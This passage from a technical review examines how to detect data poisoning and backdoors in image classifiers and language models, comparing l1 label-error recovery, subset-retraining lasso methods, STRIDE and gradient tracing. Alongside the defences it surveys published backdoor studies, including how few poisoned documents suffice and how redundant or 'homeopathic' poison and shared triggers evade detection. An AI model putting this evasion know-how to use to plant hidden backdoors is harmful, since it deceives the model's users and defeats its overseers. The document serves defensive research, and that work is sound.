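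The closest measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, who normally start from features that a network has learned from unlabeled images. When they started from random features instead, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 24.3% with 80% uniform flips, but by only one or two points with 40% wrong labels. Good starting features also improve accuracy directly, so this test doesn't isolate their effect on detecting wrong labels. The failure of random control labels is more direct evidence that learned patterns can hide wrong labels, although nobody had chosen those labels to cause harm.

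A backdoor could make the problem worse. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to 100 pictures of dogs and labels them as cats, and the network develops a feature that equals 1 when the mark is present and 0 otherwise. The regression can give this feature a coefficient of +1 for cat and −1 for dog. The false labels then fit as well as correct ones, no other prediction changes, and the l1 penalty on those images can be zero. In the noiseless case, the regression flags none of them at any value of λ. SOP would miss them for a similar reason if the network learned the mark early, before the residuals on those images had built up.

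This is an argument from the model, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the features contain the mark. If they don't, the poisoned images look like ordinary dogs with the wrong label, and l1 recovery has a good chance of finding them. Learning the starting features without labels or compressing them to a few dimensions might help the defender, because a small mark explains little of the variation between images and so may be left out.

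The splitting in Knockoffs-SPR might also help when poison is rare. Each half of a piece contains about 375 images. If 100 of the 50,000 images are marked, a given half has about a 47% chance of containing none. A model fitted to that half can't learn to link the mark to the attacker's label, so marked images in the other half should have large residuals. But if the attacker marks 500 images, that chance falls to about 2%.

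### Poisoned images with correct labels

The attacker can also add the mark to 100 dog pictures and leave their labels as "dog". The network may learn that the mark indicates a dog, and later classify a marked cat as a dog. This is a clean-label attack. Because there are no label errors to recover, a detector that looks for them would return an empty list even if it knew the true class of every image. How often such an attack succeeds can only be determined by experiment.

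Some correctly labelled poison leaves a trace in the features. An attacker might change a dog picture so subtly that people still see a dog, but a network trained on clean data gives it the features of a cat. The label "dog" fits those features badly, so there is a large error for the mean-shift model to find. The error is in x_i rather than in the label, as with the mismeasured features in Gao and Moon's example.

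A defender who trains on the poisoned data doesn't have that clean network. Their network also learns from the altered picture and may adjust its features until the label fits, much as a high-leverage row pulls a regression line towards itself. The defender could avoid this by taking the features from a network trained on data the attacker couldn't reach, but that wouldn't expose the marked dogs, because their features and labels both correctly indicate a dog.

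## Tests that retrain on random subsets of the data

Marked dog pictures with correct labels contain no label errors for l1 recovery to find, but they can still change how the network behaves, and a defender can measure that change directly. If a trained network classifies a marked cat as a dog, the defender can train many new networks, each on a different random subset of the training data, and record the probability each one gives to "dog" for the same picture. A regression can then estimate how much each training example contributes to the mistake.

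For model m, let b_m be the recorded behaviour, and let z_mi be 1 if that model's subset included row i and 0 otherwise. Subset retraining approximates the behaviour as

b_m = w_0 + Σ_i w_i z_mi + noise,

where w_i is the influence of row i. It estimates the influences with a lasso:

minimise Σ_m (b_m − w_0 − Σ_i w_i z_mi)² + λ Σ_i |w_i| over w_0 and w.

The l1 penalty now applies to influences instead of label errors, and the method assumes that only a few rows matter for this one behaviour. *DsDm* (2024), a paper on selecting training data, points out that an ordinary regression would also find the right weights given enough models. Training that many models takes a lot of compute, and the penalty lets the defender use fewer models than there are rows.

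### The poisoner has to move first

In l1 recovery, the rows' features make up the regression's design matrix, so a poisoner who writes features can give a row enough leverage to escape detection. Subset retraining instead uses a design matrix that records which rows the defender randomly drew for each subset. A poisoned row appears in about as many subsets as any other row, whatever it contains, and the poisoner has to finish the attack before the draws.

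This makes the conditions for the lasso much easier to meet. Suppose 50 of 50,000 rows are poisoned and the defender trains 12,500 models on random halves of the data. Across those models, the correlation between the presence of any two rows is typically about 0.007 in absolute value. For an innocent row, the absolute correlations with all 50 poisoned rows add up to about 0.36. This total corresponds to the incoherence sum in Zhang and colleagues' theorems, which must stay below 1. It is about the same whichever 50 rows the poisoner picks.

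For subset retraining, the defender needs a bad output to trace back to the training data. A backdoor produces none until someone uses the trigger, so the method is mainly useful for investigating an attack after it has happened.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, avoid this requirement by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They treat a trigger as a feature like any other, such as a cat's ears or a patch of grass. A feature is strong if adding one training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. To measure this for a simple backdoor, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, changed their labels to one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection algorithm looks for the strongest feature and flags the rows that contain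 it.

They argue that every defence needs some assumption of this kind, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from an honest feature. When they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone, adding a hat to another animal pushed the model towards "cat". In ImageNet, a tennis ball already works as a trigger, although nobody tampered with the data. If a backdoor isn't the strongest feature, some other feature would make a better trigger. But on clean data, a rule that flags rows with the strongest feature would flag honest rows.

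### The average marginal effect

The simplest way to measure a row's influence is to remove it from the full training set and retrain. Removing one poisoned row often has almost no measurable effect. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted 50 images with a red square and a false label in CIFAR-10. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not weaken the attack. In a version with 20 planted images, a standard approximation to single-row removal ranked only two of them in its top 190.

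They therefore measure what a row adds to smaller subsets. The average marginal effect of a row is the expected change in the behaviour when that row joins a random subset of the others. To draw a subset, Lin and colleagues first pick an inclusion probability p from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then include each row with that probability. (If p could take any value between 0 and 1 with equal chance, the average marginal effect would equal the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a group's result.)

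If every subset included each row with probability p = ½, presence could be coded as +1 and absence as −1, and each regression coefficient would be half of the row's average marginal effect. With several values of p, the code becomes 1/p for presence and −1/(1 − p) for absence, up to a common scale factor. This code averages to zero at every p, so the columns for different rows are uncorrelated. With unlimited models, each coefficient is exactly proportional to the row's average marginal effect, even if the effects of different rows aren't additive. Interactions make the estimates noisier but don't bias them.

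The number of models needed depends mostly on how many rows are influential. Let N be the number of rows, or groups of rows, whose effects the regression estimates, and suppose only k of them have any effect. With M models and a suitable λ, the total error of the estimated effects is at most a constant times √(k log N / M). A fixed accuracy therefore requires on the order of k log N models. Doubling a dataset of 50,000 rows raises this number by only 6%, while doubling k roughly doubles it. The best earlier method for estimating Shapley values needed on the order of N log log N models.

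This bound limits the total error of the estimated effects. It doesn't guarantee that the rows with nonzero estimates are the right ones, or determine which λ the defender should use. Lin and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, taking the largest value whose error is within one standard deviation of the lowest error. This gives shorter lists than the λ with the lowest error would.

### Dummy rows to limit false accusations

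To limit how many rows are listed by mistake, Lin and colleagues add a dummy column, called a knockoff, for every real row. They fill it in at random with the same probability p but never use it to build a subset. A dummy can't have influenced any model, so its coefficient shows how large a coefficient can get by chance. The control labels in Knockoffs-SPR serve a similar purpose.

Each row's score W is its own coefficient minus its dummy's, with negative coefficients counted as zero. An innocent row's W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of rows with W at or below −τ estimates how many innocent rows have W at or above τ. The method flags every row with W at or above τ, using the smallest τ at which this estimate is at most a chosen fraction q of the number of flagged rows.

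In most of their tests q is 0, so a row is listed only if it beats its dummy by more than any dummy beats its row. If we go down the scores in order of size, each innocent row is as likely to lose to its dummy as to beat it, and the list ends at the first row that loses. On average, at most one innocent row is listed before that.

### How many poisoned rows it found

Lin and colleagues tested the method on several attacks. In the table, precision is the share of flagged items that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the method flagged. The number of models follows from the multiple of k log₂ N used in each test.

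| Attack | Poisoned items | Precision | Recall | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 4,960 images | 96.1% | 100% | 980 |
| Red square, CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 images | 96.9% | 54.4% | 12,500 |
| Red square, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 49,970 images | 95.3% | 58.8% | 2,500 |
| False labels, handwritten digits | 10 of 3,578 writers | 100% | 78.9% | 1,900 |
| Red square, CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 50 of 50,000 images | 97.5% | 87.1% | 18,700 |
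| Red square, CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 20 of 49,970 images | 99.0% | 64.8% | 15,000 |
| Watermark, ImageNet, fine-tuned | 5 of 5,025 web sources | 100% | 78.0% | 740 |
| Trigger sentence, Amazon reviews, fine-tuned | 11 of 1,000 groups of reviews | 99.0% | 97.3% | 2,600 |

Few of the flagged items were clean. In the test with 50 poisoned images and models trained from scratch, a typical list contained about 27 of the poisoned images and one clean image, as the coin-toss argument predicts, and missed the other 23 or so poisoned images.

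Poison Frogs is the most interesting case because the method found all ten poisoned images even though the attack is clean-label. But this was an easy setting, in which the learner retrained only the last layer of an existing network on a small dataset.

Training one CIFAR-10 model from scratch took 108.5 seconds, so training 12,500 models one after another would take about 16 days. The fine-tuned versions instead briefly train the poisoned model further on each subset, which took 7.9 seconds per model, or about 41 hours for 18,700 models. But fine-tuning has to erase a backdoor the model has already learned, which makes the measurements noisier. With the 20-image attack and the same number of models, recall was 0.8% with fine-tuning and 58.8% with training from scratch.

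The defender can reuse the same models to investigate any number of suspicious outputs. However, the researchers used the true number of poisoned items to decide how many models to train, and a real defender wouldn't know that number.

In three of the tests, the regression had one column for each writer, web source or group of reviews instead of one for each row. This suits the movie-ratings example, where the company wants to identify hired users, not individual ratings. It also allows a two-stage search. Lin and colleagues divided about 307,000 Amazon reviewers into 308 groups and poisoned 15 reviewers in two of them. They used the regression first to find suspect groups, then to find suspect reviewers within those groups, with the same models both times. With 1,588 models, this method identified 60% of the poisoned reviewers and wrongly flagged almost no others, while a single regression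 on all the reviewers identified none.

Running the subset regression on one particular output also separates attacks from each other. The researchers put three triggers into one dataset, with 20 images each. SCAn, a detector that looks for unusual clusters and needs some clean data, put nearly all the poisoned images into one group along with many clean ones. The regression flagged mostly images from the attack in question, with a precision of 96–97% and a recall of 66–90%. On the single attack with 50 images, a modified SCAn that scored each image did about as well as the regression. With 20 images and a similar recall, only 11% of the images that SCAn flagged were poisoned, compared with 95% for the regression.

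### Whether influences add up

The best evidence that influences are nearly additive comes from clean data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they recorded every network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, and fitted a lasso to these margins. They used the fitted influences to predict the margins of networks trained on new random halves. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins, once these were averaged over 100 networks per subset to remove the randomness of training.

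The predictions also worked for subsets that weren't random. For removals of between 10 and 1,280 chosen images, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. Without the l1 penalty, a regression on 300,000 networks predicted worse than one on 10,000 networks with the best λ.

Honest rows can be very influential too. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing about 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the data) made the network misclassify the test image. When Lin and colleagues applied their method to ordinary predictions on part of ImageNet, it returned training images with similar colours, textures or scenes. They had to lower λ to get these lists, because the higher value used in the poisoning tests flagged few images or none. A long list at the higher value may therefore be a sign of poisoning, but the defender would still have to inspect the rows.

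### Redundant poison

A poisoner can make influences much less additive by planting more rows than the attack needs. Suppose there are 20 poisoned rows and any five of them are enough to install a backdoor. Adding one poisoned row to a subset then makes a difference only if the subset already contains exactly four of the other 19. If each row is included with probability p, the marginal effect of one poisoned row is

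C(19, 4) · p⁴ · (1 − p)¹⁵,

where C(19, 4) = 3,876 is the number of ways to choose four rows from 19.

| Share of data sampled | Models with the backdoor | Marginal effect of one poisoned row |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Nearly 100% | 0.000001 |
| 50% | 99.4% | 0.007 |
| 25% | 59% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.08 |

When each subset contains half of the data, nearly every model has the backdoor, so the regression has little variation to explain. When each subset contains a quarter of the data, only some models have the backdoor, and each poisoned row has a clear effect.

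Suppose the dataset has 50,000 rows, and the recorded behaviour also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. By a rough calculation, the defender would need about 800 models, each trained on a quarter of the data, for a typical poisoned row to stand out from the largest chance effect among the innocent rows. If each model were trained on half the data, the defender would need about 73,000. This calculation treats each row separately, so the exact numbers for a lasso would differ.

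Drawing subsets of several sizes protects against a bad choice of p. With Lin and colleagues' four values of p, the average marginal effect in this example is 0.066, about nine times the effect at p = 1/2. In their experiments, the best value of p varied between attacks, and even between test images for the same attack.

When p was always one half, recall in the handwriting test fell from 78.9% to 7.8%, with the number of models kept at the same multiple of k log N. In the test with 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it fell from 54.4% to 3.2%, though that comparison also halved the number of models. Everything the method flagged was still poisoned, but it missed most of the poisoned rows.

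Those attacks were redundant by accident, but a poisoner who knew the defence could deliberately plant 200 rows when five are enough. The most informative subsets would then contain about 2% of the data. For CIFAR-10 that is 1,000 images, too few to train a good classifier from scratch. At p = 20%, the lowest value that Lin and colleagues used for training from scratch, one row's marginal effect would be about 10⁻¹⁴, too small to detect with any feasible number of models.

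The defender may be able to respond by training on very small subsets, since fine-tuned models still work on them. Lin and colleagues sampled as little as 1% of the data when fine-tuning. Recording a margin instead of a probability may also help. A margin can keep growing after the classification has changed, so the sixth poisoned row may still have a visible effect. Planting more rows also exposes the attacker to other detectors. SCAn needed about 100 poisoned images to cluster before it became accurate against one CIFAR-10 attack, and about 300 against the other.

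None of these studies tests a poisoner who chooses the amount of redundancy to defeat the regression. The closest is a simulation by Lin and colleagues in which any two of three particular rows, out of 1,000, are enough to produce the behaviour. Their estimator handled it well, but two out of three is very little redundancy. The experiments show that accidental redundancy can hide most of the poisoned rows if the subsets are too large. It is still unknown how much a deliberate attacker could gain against a defender who samples many subset sizes.

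### Simulated retraining for language models

Retraining a large language model thousands of times costs far too much. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, replace retraining with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by using or adjusting the numbers it computes internally, without changing its weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Assign every training row to a small, fixed number of random subsets.
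2. For each subset, learn a small correction to the outputs of the finished model that imitates the effect of training on that subset. The correction depends on the model's internal activations.
3. For a given output, apply each correction in turn and record how much the model's loss on that output changes.
4. Run a lasso of these changes on which rows each subset contained.

During training, each correction should improve predictions on the rows in its own subset, leave predictions on other rows unchanged, and have an effect that is close to additive with those of other corrections. If influences were exactly additive and only k of the n rows mattered, l1 minimisation could recover them from on the order of k log(n/k) subsets. The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets for 11.4 million training examples. With 50 influential rows, k log(n/k) is about 617, so 1,000 is plausible, although the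 formula omits a constant factor.

Dagli and colleagues compared STRIDE's predicted effects for 256 subsets with the effects of actually retraining on them. The rank correlation, where 1 would be perfect, was between 0.16 and 0.18 for language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The best competing method scored between 0.14 and 0.16 on the three smaller models and was too slow to finish on the largest, which took STRIDE under ten hours. STRIDE is faster and somewhat more accurate than competing methods, but a correlation of 0.17 means its predictions account for only about 3% of the variation in the subsets' ranks.

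STRIDE also can't show that influences in language models are additive, because its training pushes the simulated effects towards additivity. Without that training goal, the correlation for the smallest model fell from 0.158 to 0.096. The evidence on sparsity is mixed. For models trained from scratch, the lasso typically gave nonzero influence to about 55 rows out of millions, but the penalty favours short lists whether or not the true influences are sparse. For fine-tuning on four instruction datasets, STRIDE gave nonzero influence to between 32% and 40% of the rows, far too many for a guarantee that relies on only a few rows being influential.

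In the test closest to poisoning, Dagli and colleagues leaked problems from a mathematics benchmark into the training data of a small language model, copying each one 100 times. The trained models solved 82–90% of the leaked problems but only about 10–12% of the others. For each leaked problem, they checked whether its training copy had one of the 100 highest or 100 lowest influence scores.

| Method | Share of leaked problems traced |
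|---|---|
| Random choice | About 1% |
| STRIDE alone | 32.6% |
| LoGRA, which uses gradients | 62.1% |
| Either STRIDE or LoGRA | 74.2% |

STRIDE found some copies that LoGRA missed, though it did much worse by itself. The 12-point gain is approximate, because the LoGRA figure covers nine models and the combined figure only seven. The test also counts a copy as found if its score is strongly negative, which would mean the copy pushed the model away from the answer. In one of the models, LoGRA gave such scores to the copies of 12 of the 45 leaked problems.

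Leaked problems also differ from poison in that they teach the model correct answers, and their text is identical to the question the defender asks about. A text-similarity method found 92% of the copies, and worked about equally well whether or not the model had memorised them. A poisoned row may share nothing with the bad output except a short trigger, so a search for similar text could miss it.

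## Tests on poisoned language models

Sparse recovery suits a poisoned language model only if a few training documents cause the bad behaviour. If the defender estimates each document's influence from random subsets, the influence of a group of documents should also roughly equal the sum of their individual influences. Experiments with backdoors in language models support the first condition but are evidence against the second.

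### A few hundred documents

Language models first learn from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is more than most attackers could write. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

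The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. This effect is measurable during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests shows up only after the model has learned to refuse them.

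The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but never with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The poisoned documents are extremely sparse. If every document were as long as the average poisoned one, the largest model's dataset would contain about 155 million documents. Ignoring constants, the k log₂ N rule for subset retraining implies that finding the 250 poisoned documents would require training about 5,700 models for the smallest dataset and 6,800 for the largest, which is far too many at 13 billion parameters each.

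The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

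According to this formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about three more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit equally well.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour and the training settings. For one backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a backdoor that makes a model call software tools without the user seeing. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000.

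Later training can also remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues simulated alignment training and found that 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A similar procedure almost eliminated one in a smaller model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows a 4-billion-parameter model from pretraining on 100 billion tokens through three further stages. When poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the pretraining data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage, reinforcement learning. The lower rate amounts to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents contained. A backdoor planted with a few hundred documents may therefore not survive later training, although this experiment had only one run per setting.

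A poisoner who wants to make a model worse at everything needs a larger share of the data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much harder clean text became for a model to predict as the poisoned fraction ε grew. The damage followed a power law, Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Under such a law, a fixed number of bad documents does less damage as the dataset grows. The evidence for sparsity in backdoor attacks therefore doesn't extend to poisoning in general.

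### Backdoors that form all at once

A threshold between 100 and 250 documents is a problem for any method that adds up influences. *SilentCall* provides more direct evidence of a threshold, since the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor formed but not how strong it was.

Suppose a poisoner plants 250 documents and the backdoor forms whenever the training data contains at least 150 of them. A random half of the data contains about 125, give or take 8, so almost no model trained on half the data has the backdoor. Adding one more poisoned document raises the chance of a backdoor by only about 0.0004. In subsets with 60% of the data, the same document raises it by about 0.05, which is close to the maximum for any subset size.

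Even that is only a quarter of the best effect in the earlier example with 20 poisoned rows, so the defender would need more than ten times as many models. Real backdoors probably form more gradually than this, so the choice of subset size would matter less.

### Poison that needs clean data

The strongest evidence against additivity comes from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, poisoned examples that did little or nothing by themselves produced a backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind.

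In the main experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a particular name. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name, and never when it didn't.

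The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned data | Unwanted behaviour | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 outdated bird names | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
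| 500 mislabelled digit images | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third experiment, the training set always had 970 examples, and the model gave misaligned answers most often when only 20% or 27% of the examples were poisoned. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so this effect was much weaker than the others. The last experiment found the effect in a small image classifier, which shows that it isn't limited to language models.

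More poisoned data was a poor substitute for clean data. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, Qwen3-8B gave German answers at most 4% of the time. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists didn't help either.

The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. The rate of German answers fell to zero when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, and also when they removed the names from all the training prompts.

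### Task or trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression. The model can attribute the German to two features of a poisoned example: the task (continuing a list) or the trigger (the name). Let b_task and b_trig be the amounts it attributes to each. In the poisoned data the two features always occur together, so only the sum b_task + b_trig matters for the fit. A penalty that keeps the model close to its original state decides how to divide the sum:

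a·b_task² + c·b_trig².

The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task is a much more prominent feature than a single name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the optimal division attributes only 50/1,550, or 3%, to the trigger. An ordinary question contains the name but not the number task, so the model produces almost no German.

A clean example contains the task without the German, and so counts as evidence against b_task. In the regression, each one adds q to the penalty a, where q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that appears in an ordinary question with the trigger is

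L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists with q = 1 raises L to 0.76, but adding 95,000 more poisoned lists leaves it at 0.03. This pattern resembles the experimental result, but the researchers chose a and c for illustration, and L is not a response rate.

The formula doesn't cover all of their results. In one setting, 50,000 poisoned lists, with no clean data, taught a different model to answer in German. With a dataset of risky financial advice, the poison also worked without clean data, and the researchers found no homeopathic effect. They tested only two small language models, mostly by training a small set of added weights.

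These results don't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data made little difference. In that study's main fine-tuning experiments, each dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests without the trigger that were answered with refusals, so the contrast that teaches a model to rely on the trigger was always present.

### Why rows can't be scored one at a time

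Suppose a company buys fine-tuning data from several suppliers and tests each batch by training a model on it alone. A batch of poisoned number lists would pass this test, because the backdoor appears only when the company combines the batches. Reading the rows wouldn't reveal the poison either, because each list is a good answer to its prompt, just as poisoned images can have correct labels.

A poisoned row's influence also depends on the other rows, so a regression has no fixed value to estimate. In the formula with 5,000 poisoned lists, adding one more raises L more than 500 times as much with 100,000 clean lists as with no clean lists.

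Clean rows have influence too, and sometimes more of it. When q = 1, the effect of one more clean row divided by the effect of one more poisoned row is

(n_p/(a + n_c))².

With 5,000 poisoned lists and 1,000 clean ones, a clean list has about 23 times as much influence as a poisoned one, so even a perfectly accurate ranking by influence would put the clean lists at the top. With 100,000 clean lists, each poisoned list has about 400 times as much influence as a clean one.

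The average marginal effect might still work in that second case, because large random subsets would contain both kinds of list in about the right proportions. But 5,000 influential rows are not very sparse, and by the k log₂ N rule, finding them would take about 83,000 fine-tuned models. Clarke and colleagues found that about 500 poisoned lists were enough alongside 100,000 clean ones, which would reduce the number of models to roughly 8,000.

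### Tracing a bad output through the model's internal states

Other methods avoid retraining and l1 penalties altogether. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduce representation gradient tracing, which looks for training examples that resemble a bad output inside the model:

1. Choose one layer of the network, using a small set of sample inputs.
2. For every training example, record the internal state at the end of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at the start of the response. The gradient describes how that state would have to change to make the response more likely.
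3. Record the same two quantities for the bad output.
4. Rank the training examples by how closely their records match it.

The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which 5% were poisoned. The poisoned prompts began with a trigger, and their responses had an altered sentiment. For a typical bad output, more than 99% of the 250 examples the new method ranked highest were poisoned. Six competing methods, which use gradients with respect to the model's weights, did little better than chance, with 4–8% of their top 250 poisoned. When the poison consisted of harmful answers instead of a backdoor, the best competing method reached 24–29%, and the new method reached 97–99%.

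The method is also fast, taking about 22 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model in the harmful-answer test. It remained accurate on a 70-billion-parameter model.

This was a favourable test because the same trigger appeared in the same position in all the poisoned examples and in the prompts that produced the bad outputs. That gave a search for similar internal states a very clear pattern to find. The scores also measure only how high the poisoned examples rank, not whether removing them would stop the behaviour.

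The defender needs the model's weights, the full fine-tuning dataset and an example of the bad output, which for a backdoor means that someone has already found the trigger. The method only ranks the training examples, so the defender must also decide how far down the ranking to go. Li and colleagues knew that there were 250 poisoned examples, but a defender usually wouldn't know the number. The attacks in these tests followed fixed recipes and were not designed to evade the tracing. A poisoner who knew the method might try to make the poisoned examples differ from one another inside the model.

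### Filtering with a reference set

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) start from a reference set of unsafe responses and look for training examples that would push the model's weights in a similar direction, so they don't need a particular incident to investigate.

The first test used two models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Each model's own misaligned answers served as the reference set for scoring 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other, compared with 50% by chance.

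Even at the better figure, the method would wrongly flag many good rows if bad rows were rare. Suppose 1% of the rows are bad and the scores of good and bad rows follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that catches half the bad rows would then flag about 12 good rows for every bad one.

Reddy and colleagues then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe responses. This took about an hour on eight specialised processors. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and trained three small models on the rest. An automated attack that adds text to harmful requests succeeded less often on all three:

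| Model | All data | Filtered by a language-model judge | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The models mostly kept their other abilities. But this filter removes a fixed share of the data however many bad rows there are, like the image method that always sets aside half. It removed nearly 188,000 examples, including arithmetic word problems and simple programming tasks, and nobody knows which of them did any harm.

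Reddy and colleagues point out that no adversary crafted either the insecure code or the harmful examples in Tulu 3. Their results therefore don't show how the filter would perform against deliberate poisoning, let alone poisoning by someone who knew the reference set.

*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for text classifiers that works without a bad output or a set of unsafe responses, but the user must know which class the poisoner wants the model to choose. The filter trains a temporary model, measures how much each word raises that class's score, and removes the examples in that class that contain the most influential words. It targets triggers that look natural, such as an ordinary medical term in a clinical dataset. Because the cutoff is a percentile of the word scores, the filter flags some words even when the data are clean. The paper's new attacks exploit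 weaknesses in earlier defences, not in SCOUT.

### l1 flagging on preference data

No published study appears to have applied l1 recovery of label errors to a deliberately poisoned language-model dataset. The lasso that found poisoned groups of Amazon reviews and the one in STRIDE estimate influences rather than label errors. The closest work is *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024).

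They use preference data, in which each row contains two answers to a prompt and records which one a person preferred. A standard model gives each answer a reward and turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that the person prefers the first. Bukharin and colleagues add an error δ_i to that difference for each row, with an l1 penalty on the errors. If m_i is the preferred answer's reward minus the other's, the best error for fixed rewards is

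δ_i = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m_i, 0).

The method therefore flags a row when the model gives the person's choice a probability below 1 − λ. As in l1 recovery for regression, a flagged row still influences the model, but with a strength of at most λ.

The accompanying theorem bounds the error in the learned rewards, assuming a finite number of possible prompts and answers, but it does not guarantee anything about which rows the method flags. At the theorem's value of λ, a nonzero δ_i always adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss, so the method would flag nothing. The experiments used other values of λ.

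When Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on public dialogue and summarisation datasets, the method flagged 1.2% of the dialogue rows and 10.8% of the summarisation rows. Another language model, Claude 3, agreed with the human label less often on flagged rows than on the others, so at least some of the flags probably marked real mistakes. The method also improved the trained models. In the dialogue test, a judge preferred their answers to a reference model's 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for standard training.

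The researchers also flipped some of the labels at random, and their method again did better than standard training. But they didn't test it on a backdoor. A shared trigger could hide the poisoned rows, just as a learned mark hides poisoned pictures. Once the model gives the poisoner's preferred answer a high reward whenever the trigger appears, δ_i is zero for those rows.

Handling noisy preferences may not protect against deliberate poisoning. In the *PoisonBench* (2024) tests, rDPO, a training method designed for noisy preference labels, was more vulnerable to attack.
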